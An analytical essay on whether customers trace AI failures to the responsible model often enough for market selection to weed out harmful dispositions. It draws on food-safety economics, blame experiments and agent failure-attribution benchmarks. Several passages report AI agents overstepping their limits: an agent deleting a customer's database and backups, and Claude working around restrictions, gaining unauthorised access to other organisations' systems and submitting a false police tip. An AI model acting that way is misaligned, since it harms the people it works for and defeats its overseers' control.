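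Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of fitness, which gives large losses more weight than the ordinary average does. If a carrier drops to a tenth of its use when customers trace a failure to it, it breaks even at one traced failure in 46 quarters by the ordinary average, but at one in 117 by the logarithmic average. If it loses all its use, the logarithm is minus infinity, and any positive rate of traced failures will eventually eliminate the lineage.

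This qualification applies only to a single lineage, or to a group of carriers that all fail at the same time. When carriers fail at different times, the survivors keep growing. Suppose there are four carriers, each independently has a 1% chance of failing per quarter, and any failure ends that carrier's lineage. Each has a 37% chance of surviving 25 years, and there is an 84% chance that at least one does. By then, a survivor would have about seven times as much use as a careful lineage that started at the same size, so customers would be relying most on the carriers that had not yet failed.

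The logarithmic average also offers no protection before the catastrophe. It is low because of a loss of market share that comes afterward, and until then the carrier looks like a slightly better product. Buyers can learn from a deleted database and recover, but if the failure is much worse, the later fall in market share may not matter to anyone.

Customers could partly overcome the limit by reacting to the disposition instead of the lineage. If they abandoned all four carriers when one failed, each carrier would lose its customers whenever any of the four failed. With λ = 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.039 per quarter, so the expected loss is about 0.04, twice the private advantage. Selection would then work against failures that each lineage causes only once in 25 years. But customers would have to know which other models have the same disposition, and there may be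 little evidence of it before those models fail.

### Minimum traceability in food safety

Food-safety economists have derived similar thresholds, because contaminated food is also hard to trace. They study whether suppliers will choose to be careful, rather than whether careless suppliers lose market share. In both cases, the gain from carelessness has to be smaller than the penalties that reach the responsible party.

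*Traceability, Moral Hazard, and Food Safety*, by Starbird, Amanor-Boadu and Roberts, offers the closest parallel. Their supplier sells food in lots for 1.00 each and can use a careful or a careless production method. The careful method costs 0.90 per lot and contaminates 0.5% of lots, while the careless one costs 0.85 and contaminates 2%. The buyer tests every lot but takes an unrepresentative sample from half of the contaminated ones, so about half of them get through. The model assumes that every contaminated lot that gets through makes someone ill. If investigators trace the illness to the supplier, the supplier pays 10. If they can't, the loss of trust hurts every producer in the industry and costs the supplier 2.

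Starbird and colleagues derive the highest rate of untraced illness at which the careful method still pays. With their numbers, the careful method avoids about 0.0074 illnesses per lot and brings in about 0.015 more per lot through payments for clean food and fewer failed tests. The supplier must recover the remaining 0.035 of the method's extra cost by avoiding illnesses, so an illness must cost it about 4.7 on average, after subtracting the price it received for the lot. On that basis, a traced illness costs 9 and an untraced one costs 1, so the careful method pays when investigators trace at least 46% of illnesses.

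They also identify two situations in which tracing makes no difference. If a traced illness costs a supplier too little, below about 5.7 in their example, suppliers are careless even when investigators trace every case. This corresponds to the "None" entries for AI lineages. If an untraced illness costs a supplier more than 5.7, suppliers are careful even when nobody can trace anything.

That second case has no counterpart in market selection. An industry-wide loss of trust gives each supplier a reason to avoid causing one, but it hurts careful suppliers too, so it doesn't help them gain market share from careless ones. Removing the cost of untraced illness from the example raises the minimum tracing rate from 46% to 57%. So a market that relies on selection alone may need better attribution than one in which producers look ahead.

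Misplaced blame weakens market selection further by penalizing producers who did not cause the harm. Starbird and colleagues describe a Salmonella outbreak in the United States in which American tomato producers faced massive losses because the government suspected tomatoes before tracing the illness to jalapeño peppers grown in Mexico. The formal model omits such errors because in it an untraced illness never leads to an accusation against a particular innocent producer.

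A subsidy for careful production can be more effective than better tracing. If it halved the cost difference in the example from 0.05 to 0.025, the minimum tracing rate would fall from 46% to about 4%. In the lineage formula, halving b halves the threshold. The effect is larger here because failed tests and untraced illness already give the supplier some of the incentive it needs.

Pouliot and Sumner (2008), in *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality*, model a longer supply chain in which farms sell through marketers to consumers, and either a farm or a marketer can make food unsafe. They find that imperfect tracing from consumers to marketers also weakens the farms' incentives. This makes sense, since an investigator who can't identify the marketer is unlikely to find the farm. The same may be true when an AI failure has to be traced from a user to an operator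 and then to a model. If the steps succeed independently, each needs a success rate of 63% to reach a = 0.4 with two steps, or 74% with three.

Pouliot and Sumner also find that food safety declines as the number of farms and marketers grows. In the lineage formula, having more competitors helps selection because each receives a smaller share of the misplaced blame. Adding competitors to a market could therefore weaken the incentive to take care even as it improves selection for careful competitors.

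Other food models have no fixed minimum tracing rate above zero, because the buyer can adjust the payments. *A Principal-Agent Model for Investigating Traceability Systems Incentives on Food Safety* (Resende-Filho, 2007) describes a food processor that pays a supplier one amount if it traces safe food to that supplier and a lower amount if it traces unsafe food. When tracing fails, the payment does not depend on whether the food was safe. The processor can compensate for less reliable tracing by widening the gap between the two payments, but if the tracing rate is zero, the gap has no effect.

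Making up for weaker tracing can require a much larger gap between payments. In a numerical example, Resende-Filho sets the tracing rate at 80% and the payments at 15 and 0.1, a ratio of 150. The supplier's effort depends on the tracing rate times the logarithm of that ratio, so keeping the same effort at a tracing rate of 40% would take a ratio of 150², or 22,500. The processor would have to pay almost nothing for food it had traced and found unsafe. This works in the model because the supplier has logarithmic utility, which falls without limit as the payment approaches zero, just as the logarithmic average treats a total loss as infinitely bad. Ordinary quarterly selection has no such unlimited penalty, so it runs into the cap.

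In *A Principal-Agent Model for Evaluating the Economic Value of a Traceability System*, Resende-Filho and Buhr (2006) present a case study of beef damaged by injections. They find that meat packers may be able to induce the ideal behaviour from cattle producers with a low rate of successful tracing, if they design the payments well. The 2007 model assumes that the tracing system sometimes fails to find the responsible supplier but never accuses an innocent one. AI markets are unlikely to meet this assumption.

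Weaker penalties can also cancel out better tracing. According to *Rastreabilidade e Segurança do Alimento* (Resende Filho, 2008), requiring food processors to reach a minimum level of traceability may not improve safety, whereas higher fines for safety failures do. A processor with very reliable tracing can respond by offering suppliers a smaller gap between the payments. In the running example, raising a from 0.6 to 0.8 would achieve nothing if customers also became more forgiving and c fell from 0.5 to 0.375, because aλc would stay at 0.03.

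Companies may not provide enough tracing on their own. The USDA Economic Research Service notes that even a firm with a good safety record may prefer anonymity if traceability exposes it to liability and bad publicity. For AI, the more worrying problem is that developers of careful models could keep detailed logs while developers of reckless ones did not. Customers would then find it easiest to trace failures to the models that caused the fewest.

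### Partly internalised costs and insurance

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, study a related shortfall among companies that deploy AI agents. Each company decides how much to spend on verification, meaning human checks of the agents' work. It bears only a fraction of the cost to society when unverified work goes wrong, so it checks too little. As that fraction approaches zero, so does the amount of checking.

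In this model, partial attribution weakens incentives but doesn't reverse them. If the marginal cost of checking rises in proportion to the amount done, and its marginal benefit is constant, a company that bears half of the social cost does half as much checking as it should. Market selection is more fragile, because untraced failures don't reduce b. In the running example, tracing half of the damage leaves only a sixth of the net selection that full tracing would produce.

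The harm a failure does to society can also be much larger than c. An outage at a hospital might harm patients far more than the lost business harms the developer, so the developer doesn't necessarily bear the full loss even at an attribution rate of 1. A disposition that does more harm than good overall can therefore still spread in a market where every failure is attributed to the right model.

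Catalini and colleagues suggest that commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy should carry financial guarantees, such as mandatory liability insurance, in proportion to their scale and potential harm. Insurance could get around the rare-failure limit because insurers charge for the risk before any failure happens. Suppose a carrier of the disposition fails once in 100 quarters and does damage worth ten quarters of its baseline use. A boycott afterwards can reduce its use by at most 1.02 quarters' worth, which averages about 0.01 per quarter and is less than its private advantage of 0.02. A premium that covers the expected damage would be 0.1 per quarter. If the developer raised its prices to pay the premium and lost use worth a fifth of it, or 0.02 per quarter, the disposition would stop spreading.

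This works only if insurers charge carriers of the harmful disposition higher premiums than careful lineages. A uniform premium would raise everyone's costs equally, so it would cancel out like any other loss common to the whole market. Catalini and colleagues accept that insurers cannot price the risk without standardised incident reports and auditable records of what agents did, and they warn that private capital may be unable to insure the systemic effects of the most advanced systems. For failures that have never happened, insurers would have to estimate λ from near misses and tests, and a carrier that had been lucky so far would have a strong incentive to dispute the estimate.

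## How often are AI failures traced to the model that caused them?

In the eight-lineage market, selection works against the harmful disposition only if the attribution rate, a, is above 0.4. Nobody seems to have measured a for real AI models. But a penalty reaches the responsible lineage only after somebody notices that an AI system failed, works out which model it was running, and blames that model or its developer, and there is some evidence on each of these steps. If each factor is the share that survives from the step before, weighted by the penalties at stake, then

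a = noticed × identified × blamed.

Modest losses at each step compound quickly. If 80% of failures get through each of the three steps, a is 0.8³, or 0.51. If 70% get through, a is 0.34, which is too low for the running example.

### Incident records

The AI Incident Database collects news coverage of harm involving AI and merges reports of the same event into one incident. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. An older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*, puts the unknown share at almost half. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't show that tracing has improved. Taken at face value, they put the "identified" factor between roughly 0.5 and 0.65.

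I would not be right to take them at face value for a coding agent, though, because so many of the incidents are scams.

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, Meta gets implicated, but nobody reports which tools the scammers used. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, and since 2023 deepfake videos have caused more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

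In a deepfake scam, the scammer chose the model and is probably satisfied with it. The victim isn't a customer, so even a perfect record of which model made each video would produce little market selection unless other customers cared enough to leave. A company that loses its database to an AI agent can switch, because it was paying for the agent and usually knows at least which product it was using.

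A failure is easiest to trace to a model when the model's developer also runs the product. xAI develops and operates the chatbot Grok, so it was clear whose model was involved when people used Grok to sexualise images of real women and minors after an update in late December 2025. One estimate put the rate at 6,700 images an hour.

Even when a record names a developer, the name may be wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the developers "alleged", and lists OpenAI (14%) and Meta (10%) as the most common among incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers. Booth attributes the prominence of big companies to their market dominance. Accurate reporting would produce that pattern, but so would witnesses who call every chatbot ChatGPT. In the second case, some penalties that seem to fall on the developer responsible would actually fall on a rival.

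The records also leave out many of the failures that matter most for estimating a. An event enters the database only if a journalist covers it and somebody submits the coverage. Atherton describes all reporting worldwide as a fraction of what people experience. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report some incidents to authorities, but only the most serious ones. If an AI causes a company to lose data and the company blames a careless employee or a freak accident, a is zero for that failure, but no AI incident appears in the records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which describes a tracker of 1,600 incidents from the same database, warns of sampling bias and notes that nobody has yet systematically validated the tracker's classifications.

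Severity pulls the other way, because large failures count for more in a and attract more investigation. Suppose that a third of incidents have an unknown developer but would carry half the penalty of the others on average. The identified incidents then account for

(2/3 × 1)/(2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5) = 0.8

of the penalties. So a count of incidents could be too pessimistic about identification even while it is too optimistic about noticing.

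### Whom people blame when they know what happened

Customers who know which model was involved may still blame someone else. In five online experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party was to blame, how far it caused the loss, and how well it could have foreseen the loss. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party.

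In the first experiment, 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI to generate money, without saying how. The AI decided to hack bank accounts. On average, participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. Many explained their ratings by citing intent and foreseeability (26% of responses), autonomy (20%) or a broken norm (18%).

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the AI chose the means, it received more blame than the user (73.7 against 49.7). Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. When the user told it to hack the accounts, the user received more blame than the AI (86.7 against 47.4).

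The fifth experiment is the most relevant to a case like PocketOS, where Claude ran inside Cursor. Its story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. Each party's share of the total blame gives a rough idea of how customers might split a penalty.

| Story | Blame on AI or language model | Blame on agentic tool | Blame on user | Model's share of all blame |
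|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose the means | 73.7 | – | 49.7 | 60% |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 73.2 | – | 49.4 | 60% |
| User specified the hacking | 47.4 | – | 86.7 | 35% |
| Model and tool chose the means | 69.9 | 79.3 | 28.2 | 39% |
| User specified the hacking to a model and tool | 48.1 | 49.7 | 92.9 | 25% |

The shares are this reference's own calculation and should be interpreted with caution. Participants could have given every party 100 points, so they were not dividing up a fixed amount of blame. The points also don't measure how many customers a company would lose.

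With that caveat, adding a visible tool between the user and the model cuts the model's share of the blame from 60% to 39%. That is just below the break-even rate in the running example, even if customers notice every failure and identify every model. The user is also blamed less, with 28 points instead of 50. AI's total share therefore rises to 84%, but more than half of that goes to the tool. Whether the tool's share reaches the lineage depends on pass-through.

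The attribution rate also seems to depend on the disposition. People mostly blame the model when it takes reckless shortcuts, because it chose the method. A model that is too willing to carry out harmful requests fails only when a user makes one, so people mostly blame the user. In the running example, recklessness would decline at a = 0.6 and excessive compliance would spread at a = 0.35, although both might do the same amount of damage.

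In the fourth experiment, the story included the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer knew from security tests that its AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the developer similarly in both versions and saw it as an important cause of the loss. Including the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the AI had chosen the means.

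This is encouraging for market selection, since a customer who avoids the developer also avoids its lineage. The shares in the table may therefore be too low for failures that make people think about the developer. But participants read in the story exactly what the developer had done wrong, while real customers rarely know what tests a company skipped.

The third experiment swapped the roles of the human and the AI. When an AI asked a person to generate money and the person decided to hack bank accounts, the person received about 94 points of blame. An AI that made the same decision had received 74. Participants also blamed a human more than an AI for giving or following an instruction to hack. If a failure involves both a reckless AI agent and an employee who made a similar mistake, the employee will probably get more of the blame.

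Other studies that Carro and Lagnado review give mixed results. In research on self-driving cars, people blamed the system more than the human. In healthcare, they judged humans and AI about equally. In a farming scenario, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. So the 60% figure for bank hacking may not apply to other industries.

All five experiments also used an AI with no brand name, so they can't show whether people would blame one lineage in particular. The marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more readily than from one person's failure to other people. Blame that spreads to AI as a whole cancels out of the selection differential, so some of the points in the table might have no effect on market shares.

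### Tracing failures through agent logs

Agent logs allow a more direct test of identification, because researchers can compare a diagnosis with an agreed answer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent AI systems. For each of its 184 failures, experts recorded which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error.

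An agent's action at one step of a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action and continuing from there would make the run succeed. If several actions meet this test, the earliest is treated as the decisive error.

The same test could define which lineage is responsible for a failure in the market, but because it blames the earliest error, it would often clear the model. In the PocketOS case, the decisions that gave the agent access to live infrastructure and let one call delete the backups came before the agent did anything. Correcting either decision might have prevented the disaster, and so might using a more cautious model. A customer will blame the user or Railway if they look for the earliest mistake, but the agent if they look for the last.

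The three experts in Zhang and colleagues' study spent a total of 84 hours labeling the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. Few customers would spend that long on a minor failure. When the researchers used GPT-4o instead, it identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%, using the best method for each task.

Newer models attribute failures more accurately. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on logs from the benchmark. The shorter logs come from automatically generated teams of agents and average 9 steps, while the longer ones come from a hand-built system and average 29. The random-guess figures in the next table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column uses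 them to correct Opus 5's accuracy for chance.

| Logs and target | Claude Opus 5 | Random guess | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter logs, responsible agent | 67% | 29% | 0.53 |
| Shorter logs, exact step | 51% | 19% | 0.39 |
| Longer logs, responsible agent | 82% | 12% | 0.80 |
| Longer logs, exact step | 36% | 4% | 0.33 |

The correction is the accuracy minus the chance rate, divided by one minus the chance rate. It is the same as the earlier correction for blame on rivals. If every penalty lands on one of N equal lineages, then x = 1 − a, and

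a − x/(N − 1) = (a − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N),

where 1/N is the chance of guessing correctly. So an investigator who names the right suspect 67% of the time, from about three and a half suspects, provides only as much selection as one who is right 53% of the time and otherwise blames nobody.

The samples are small. The agent scores correspond to 42 correct answers out of 63 for the shorter logs and 23 out of 28 for the longer ones, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 54% to 77% and 64% to 92%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of methods on the full benchmark of 126 shorter and 58 longer logs. The best agent scores were 69% and 74%, and the best step scores were 50% and 33%. These are close to Opus 5's results, so its scores probably aren't due to chance in the sample.

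The 82% for longer logs still overstates Opus 5's ability, because the agent at fault is easy to guess in those logs. Gemma 4B, a tiny model that scored below chance on the shorter logs, named the right agent in 61% of the longer ones but found the exact step in only 7%. Zhang and colleagues found that the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent in this system, so a model can do well by naming it often. If 61% is used as the baseline, the corrected figure for Opus 5 falls from 0.80 to 0.55.

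The labels used as correct answers are also open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that expert annotators often disagree about which step caused a failure, and that one model's repeated answers disagree in much the same way. *DoVer* (2025) re-examines the labels in Who&When for cases where the recorded step looks wrong or several steps could be defended. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable answers to an ambiguous question.

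A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids most of this problem. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers inserted one known error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error caused the run to fail, so the responsible agent is known. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than errors that come from a model's own disposition.

A bigger obstacle to reading any of these scores as a value of a is that the benchmarks measure how often the failing agent is identified, and an agent is a role, such as browsing the web or checking an answer, rather than a lineage. All the agents behind the shorter logs ran on GPT-4o, so an investigator who blamed the wrong agent would still have blamed the right model. If every agent had run on a different developer's model, the same mistake would have penalized a rival developer.

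The tests are also easier than real life in some ways. The investigator has a complete log, already knows that the run failed, and has to consider only AI agents as possible causes. The customers of PocketOS also had to consider a cloud provider and a human user, and most of them presumably never saw a log.

Although GPT-4o often blamed the wrong agent in individual logs, all the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent with the most failures overall. Errors in single cases can average out, so a market could rank model lineages fairly well if it had data on enough failures from each one, but rare failures provide too few cases for this.

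### Failures that nobody noticed, and failures that people argued over

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing, but the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

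The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the disclosure to October 7. The "noticed" factor was therefore zero for everyone outside the company for 81 days. The spam label was a reasonable guess, and without Anthropic's disclosure the tip would have stayed labeled as spam.

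Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several similar cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on one of its tools. Fortune quotes the company's description of the usual pattern, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The PocketOS deletion illustrates the same disposition.

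Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, so the market penalties it avoided were probably small too. The cases also occurred during testing and internal use, not customer use. But they show that attribution can depend heavily on a developer's willingness to search its own records and publish what it finds. The report doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check how much anyone else noticed.

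Even a model's developer can miss failures the model caused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because its search had overlooked a set of transcripts. It found the fourth in August, then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had complete logs and still missed one of the four serious incidents on its first attempt, so customers without logs will probably do worse.

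In other cases everyone knows which system was involved, and the dispute is about responsibility. Carro and Lagnado mention two American teenagers who died by suicide after forming intense attachments to chatbots, one made by Character.AI and the other by OpenAI. The families are suing the companies and have to persuade a court that the chatbots caused the deaths.

A jury can divide fault between the user and the company, whereas a company may blame the user entirely, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal 2019 crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The car was running on Autopilot, and the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. If customers assigned blame in the same proportions, a would be 0.33 for that crash, even though everybody had noticed the failure and identified the system. The jury's split is close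 to what Carro and Lagnado's participants chose when the user specified the hacking, but the reverse of the survey results on self-driving cars. People who know that a driver was distracted may be less inclined to blame the machine.

### A range for the attribution rate

Combining the factors gives a rough range. In the next table, the "blamed" figures come from the experiments, and the lower "identified" figures come from the incident records. The "noticed" figures are guesses, as is the 0.9 for identifying a product that its developer sells directly.

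| Failure | Noticed | Identified | Blamed | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless act by an agent that its developer sells directly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Reckless act by a model inside another company's tool | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Harmful request carried out by a model inside another company's tool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

So a plausibly ranges from below 0.1 to about 0.5. Without any pass-through, selection works at these rates only if the expected penalty λc is at least 2 times the private advantage in the first case, about 4 times in the second and 16 times in the third. In the running example it is 2.5 times, so only the agent that its developer sells directly would face selection against recklessness.

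Pass-through could rescue the middle case. When customers identify the model, about 45% of the blame goes to the tool. Suppose that when they can't identify it, the tool and the user split all the blame in the same proportions as before, which gives the tool about 74%. The share of penalties that falls on the tool's maker is then

0.9 × (0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.74) = 0.50.

Raising effective attribution from 0.23 to 0.4 requires pass-through of at least 0.17/0.50, or about 0.34. The earlier estimates from market concentration, between 0.5 and 0.7 for programming, health and marketing, would be enough. Pass-through was probably close to zero for coding apps that all offer much the same models, so it would be too low there.

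Blaming rivals matters less here. If customers who can't identify the model that caused a failure blame a competitor instead of nobody, and spread that blame evenly across eight lineages, the rate in the middle case falls only from 0.23 to about 0.21. It would fall further if they consistently blamed a careful model.

The "noticed" column is the least reliable part of the range because unnoticed failures are missing from the records. Halving that factor halves a. The other columns combine evidence about different people and different failures. Some of it comes from news stories, which are mostly about misuse, and some from survey participants who had no account to cancel.

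Multiplying averages can also give the wrong attribution rate when failures vary a lot. Suppose that half of all penalties come from dramatic failures, for which every factor is 0.9, and half from obscure ones, for which every factor is 0.3. The average of each factor is 0.6, and 0.6³ is 0.22. But the true attribution rate is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 0.38. If the failures people notice are also the easiest to trace and blame on a model, the range above is too low.

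## What happens once a failure is traced to its model?

Tracing a failure to the right model has no effect on selection if customers keep using that model as much as before. The selection formula multiplies the attribution rate by the penalty, c, which the running example sets at half of a lineage's baseline use. That figure is a guess, and a fairly severe one. With b = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the break-even attribution rate is 0.2/c, so if a blamed model loses less than a fifth of its baseline use, the disposition spreads even when customers trace every failure.

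### Whether customers leave

No published study seems to measure how many users or how much revenue a named model lost because of an incident in 2025 or 2026. Most of the evidence on what AI failures cost comes from share prices, which reflect a whole company rather than one model. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21% of share value at five American firms, after accounting for market movements. With only five firms, one collapse could account for most of that average. Banks also mostly operate AI models rather than develop them, so their losses affect a model's use only to the extent that they lead banks to use it less. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, but careful and careless firms shared that loss, so it creates no selection against harmful dispositions.

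Online marketplaces offer a better measure of customers leaving. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers over time. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative feedback and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. After one week, the seller therefore has 0.92/1.05, or about 88%, of the sales it would otherwise have had. The value of c depends on how long the lower growth rate lasts. The next table converts several durations into a quarterly penalty and applies it to the running example.

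| How long sales shrink by 8% instead of growing by 5% | Implied c | Break-even attribution rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.12 | None |
| 2 weeks | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 4 weeks | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 13 weeks | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The penalty of 0.5 corresponds to a little over five weeks, so it is not absurd. But eBay is close to an ideal case, because every sale has one named seller, the complaint appears where the next buyer will look, and buyers can easily switch to another seller. A company that has built its software around one model can't switch so easily. Some of the fall in sales may also have had other causes. Sellers who were about to quit received more negative feedback than usual, which suggests that a few had already stopped trying.

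Later complaints had much less effect than the first, although they arrived 25% faster. If AI customers behave the same way, selection weakens after a model's first traced failure. Suppose that the first traced failure halves a carrier's use and each later one reduces it by only a tenth. Even with perfect attribution, the expected penalty after the first failure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per quarter, which is less than the private advantage of 0.02. The carrier then grows by about 1% a quarter relative to careful models, so it takes a little over 17 years to double and recover the use it lost.

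### Harm to people who are not customers

eBay buyers punish sellers who have let them down, or who might. Polluters mostly harm people who don't buy their products, and their customers react very differently. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in a company's market value after a violation with the fines, damages and clean-up costs that it had to pay. If customers, suppliers or investors had also turned against the company, its value should have fallen by more than those costs. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary, gives the size of the study as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines documented for 148.

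The falls in value were about as large as the legal penalties, which leaves little or nothing to attribute to lost reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, extended it to newer cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. An insignificant result doesn't prove that the penalty is zero, and share value is not the same as sales. Still, these two studies suggest that when an AI failure harms only outsiders, c may be close to zero even if everybody knows which model caused it.

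A fine doesn't fill the gap in the selection formula unless the developer responds by raising prices, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

Company filings provide indirect evidence about which AI harms are expensive. Companies listed in the United States must warn investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, so the harms they leave out are a rough guide to the ones they don't expect to pay for. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. They used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand.

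For half of the incidents, the company never mentioned that type of risk. The share varied enormously with the kind of harm:

- Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors, false information and security breaches.
- They disclosed it for fewer than half of the incidents involving discrimination or privacy, where victims can complain or sue.
- They disclosed it for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

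Two incidents at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in November 2024 illustrate the difference. The chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings already covered. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

Companies have become more open about failures that could hurt them. They left out the risk behind 61% of system failures in 2016–19 but only 19% in 2024–26. Since 2024, they have still left out the risk behind 96% of harms to society. Companies did disclose the risk behind 383 incidents involving the safety or limitations of AI systems, but in 245 of these cases they named only themselves as a possible victim.

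These figures do not measure c, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures rather than costs. They point out that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as big as Alphabet. A product could lose many users without the loss appearing in the company's accounts. The sample also excludes private developers, including OpenAI, even though only Alphabet had more incidents than OpenAI. But the pattern agrees with the pollution studies and suggests that c depends heavily on the disposition.

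A reckless coding agent destroys its customers' data, which gives them a strong reason to leave. A model that is too willing to write scam messages harms strangers while giving the customer what they asked for, so c is low. People already tend to blame the user in such cases, so a is low too, and the expected penalty depends on the product of a and c. If c were 0.05, the disposition would spread at any attribution rate unless its private advantage was below 0.005.

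### Whether the blame sticks

Customers who leave a model can return to it, especially if it has a new name. The working-paper version of the eBay study, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004), includes an economic model in which sellers with bad records are more likely to exit, and possibly to return under another identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies the same problem for autonomous AI agents that trade on blockchains, where anyone can register a new identity cheaply and nobody has to reveal who controls it.

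In their model, an agent's reputation consists of a score and a track record, which determine the volume of business, v, that clients entrust to it. Each period, the agent either works honestly and earns a fee φ per unit, or steals a share e of v. (Gatta and colleagues write θ for this share, but here θ already means pass-through.) A thief pays a cost κ to start again with a new identity, which attracts only a small volume, v₀. The agent values a payment next period at β times the same payment now.

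The comparison is simplest if reputation hardly changes from one job to the next. An agent that stays honest for ever earns φv in every period, worth φv/(1 − β) in total. One that steals once and then works honestly under its new identity gets

ev − κ + βφv₀/(1 − β).

Reputation does not deter the agent from stealing when the second amount is larger than the first. If the restart cost κ is low enough that the new identity is also worth exploiting, the agent steals in every period, and its total becomes ev + (βev₀ − κ)/(1 − β).

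The next table shows the results of Gatta and colleagues' formula for two levels of patience. It uses their baseline values, in which the fee is 6%, a thief can take 70%, and a new identity attracts 1% of the maximum volume.

| Weight on the next period, β | Restarting costs 0.05 | Restarting is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Steals if its volume is above 45% of the maximum | Always steals |
| 0.95 | Never steals | Steals if its volume is below 27% of the maximum |

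Among patient agents, free restarts tempt only the small ones, because an agent with a good reputation would lose too much future income by stealing. Among impatient agents, they tempt only the larger ones, because a better reputation gives an agent more to steal. Temptation rises with reputation when e exceeds φ/(1 − β), the value of an endless stream of fees, and falls when e is below it. Whether stealing is profitable also depends on κ and v₀, as the two columns show. The calculation treats a new identity's low volume as permanent, so stealing would probably be profitable more often if agents could rebuild a reputation quickly.

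Gatta and colleagues also compare a thief that must start from nothing with one that keeps its identity but has a damaged score. A complete reset punishes an established agent more, because it also loses its track record. A new name therefore helps the thief only if clients trust it more than the disgraced one. Requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals generally narrows the range of reputations at which stealing is profitable, but tying up the money also makes honest work less profitable.

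Unlike these agents, a commercial model that replaces another after a scandal doesn't start as an unknown. It loses the old version's bad record and keeps the developer's good name, so it escapes more of the blame than either kind of thief. But a large developer has a long future to protect and can't vanish with its customers' money. The greater threat to selection is therefore that customers will sincerely believe the problem belonged to the old version, rather than that a developer will deliberately exploit its reputation.

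Suppose a blamed model loses half of its use, and its successor, which still has the disposition, wins back 60% of that loss. The lasting penalty is then 0.2, so selection stops even with perfect attribution. At a = 0.6, winning back a third of the loss is enough to stop selection. Customers readily come back for a successor when they think of each version as a new product, and most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's early use came from customers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

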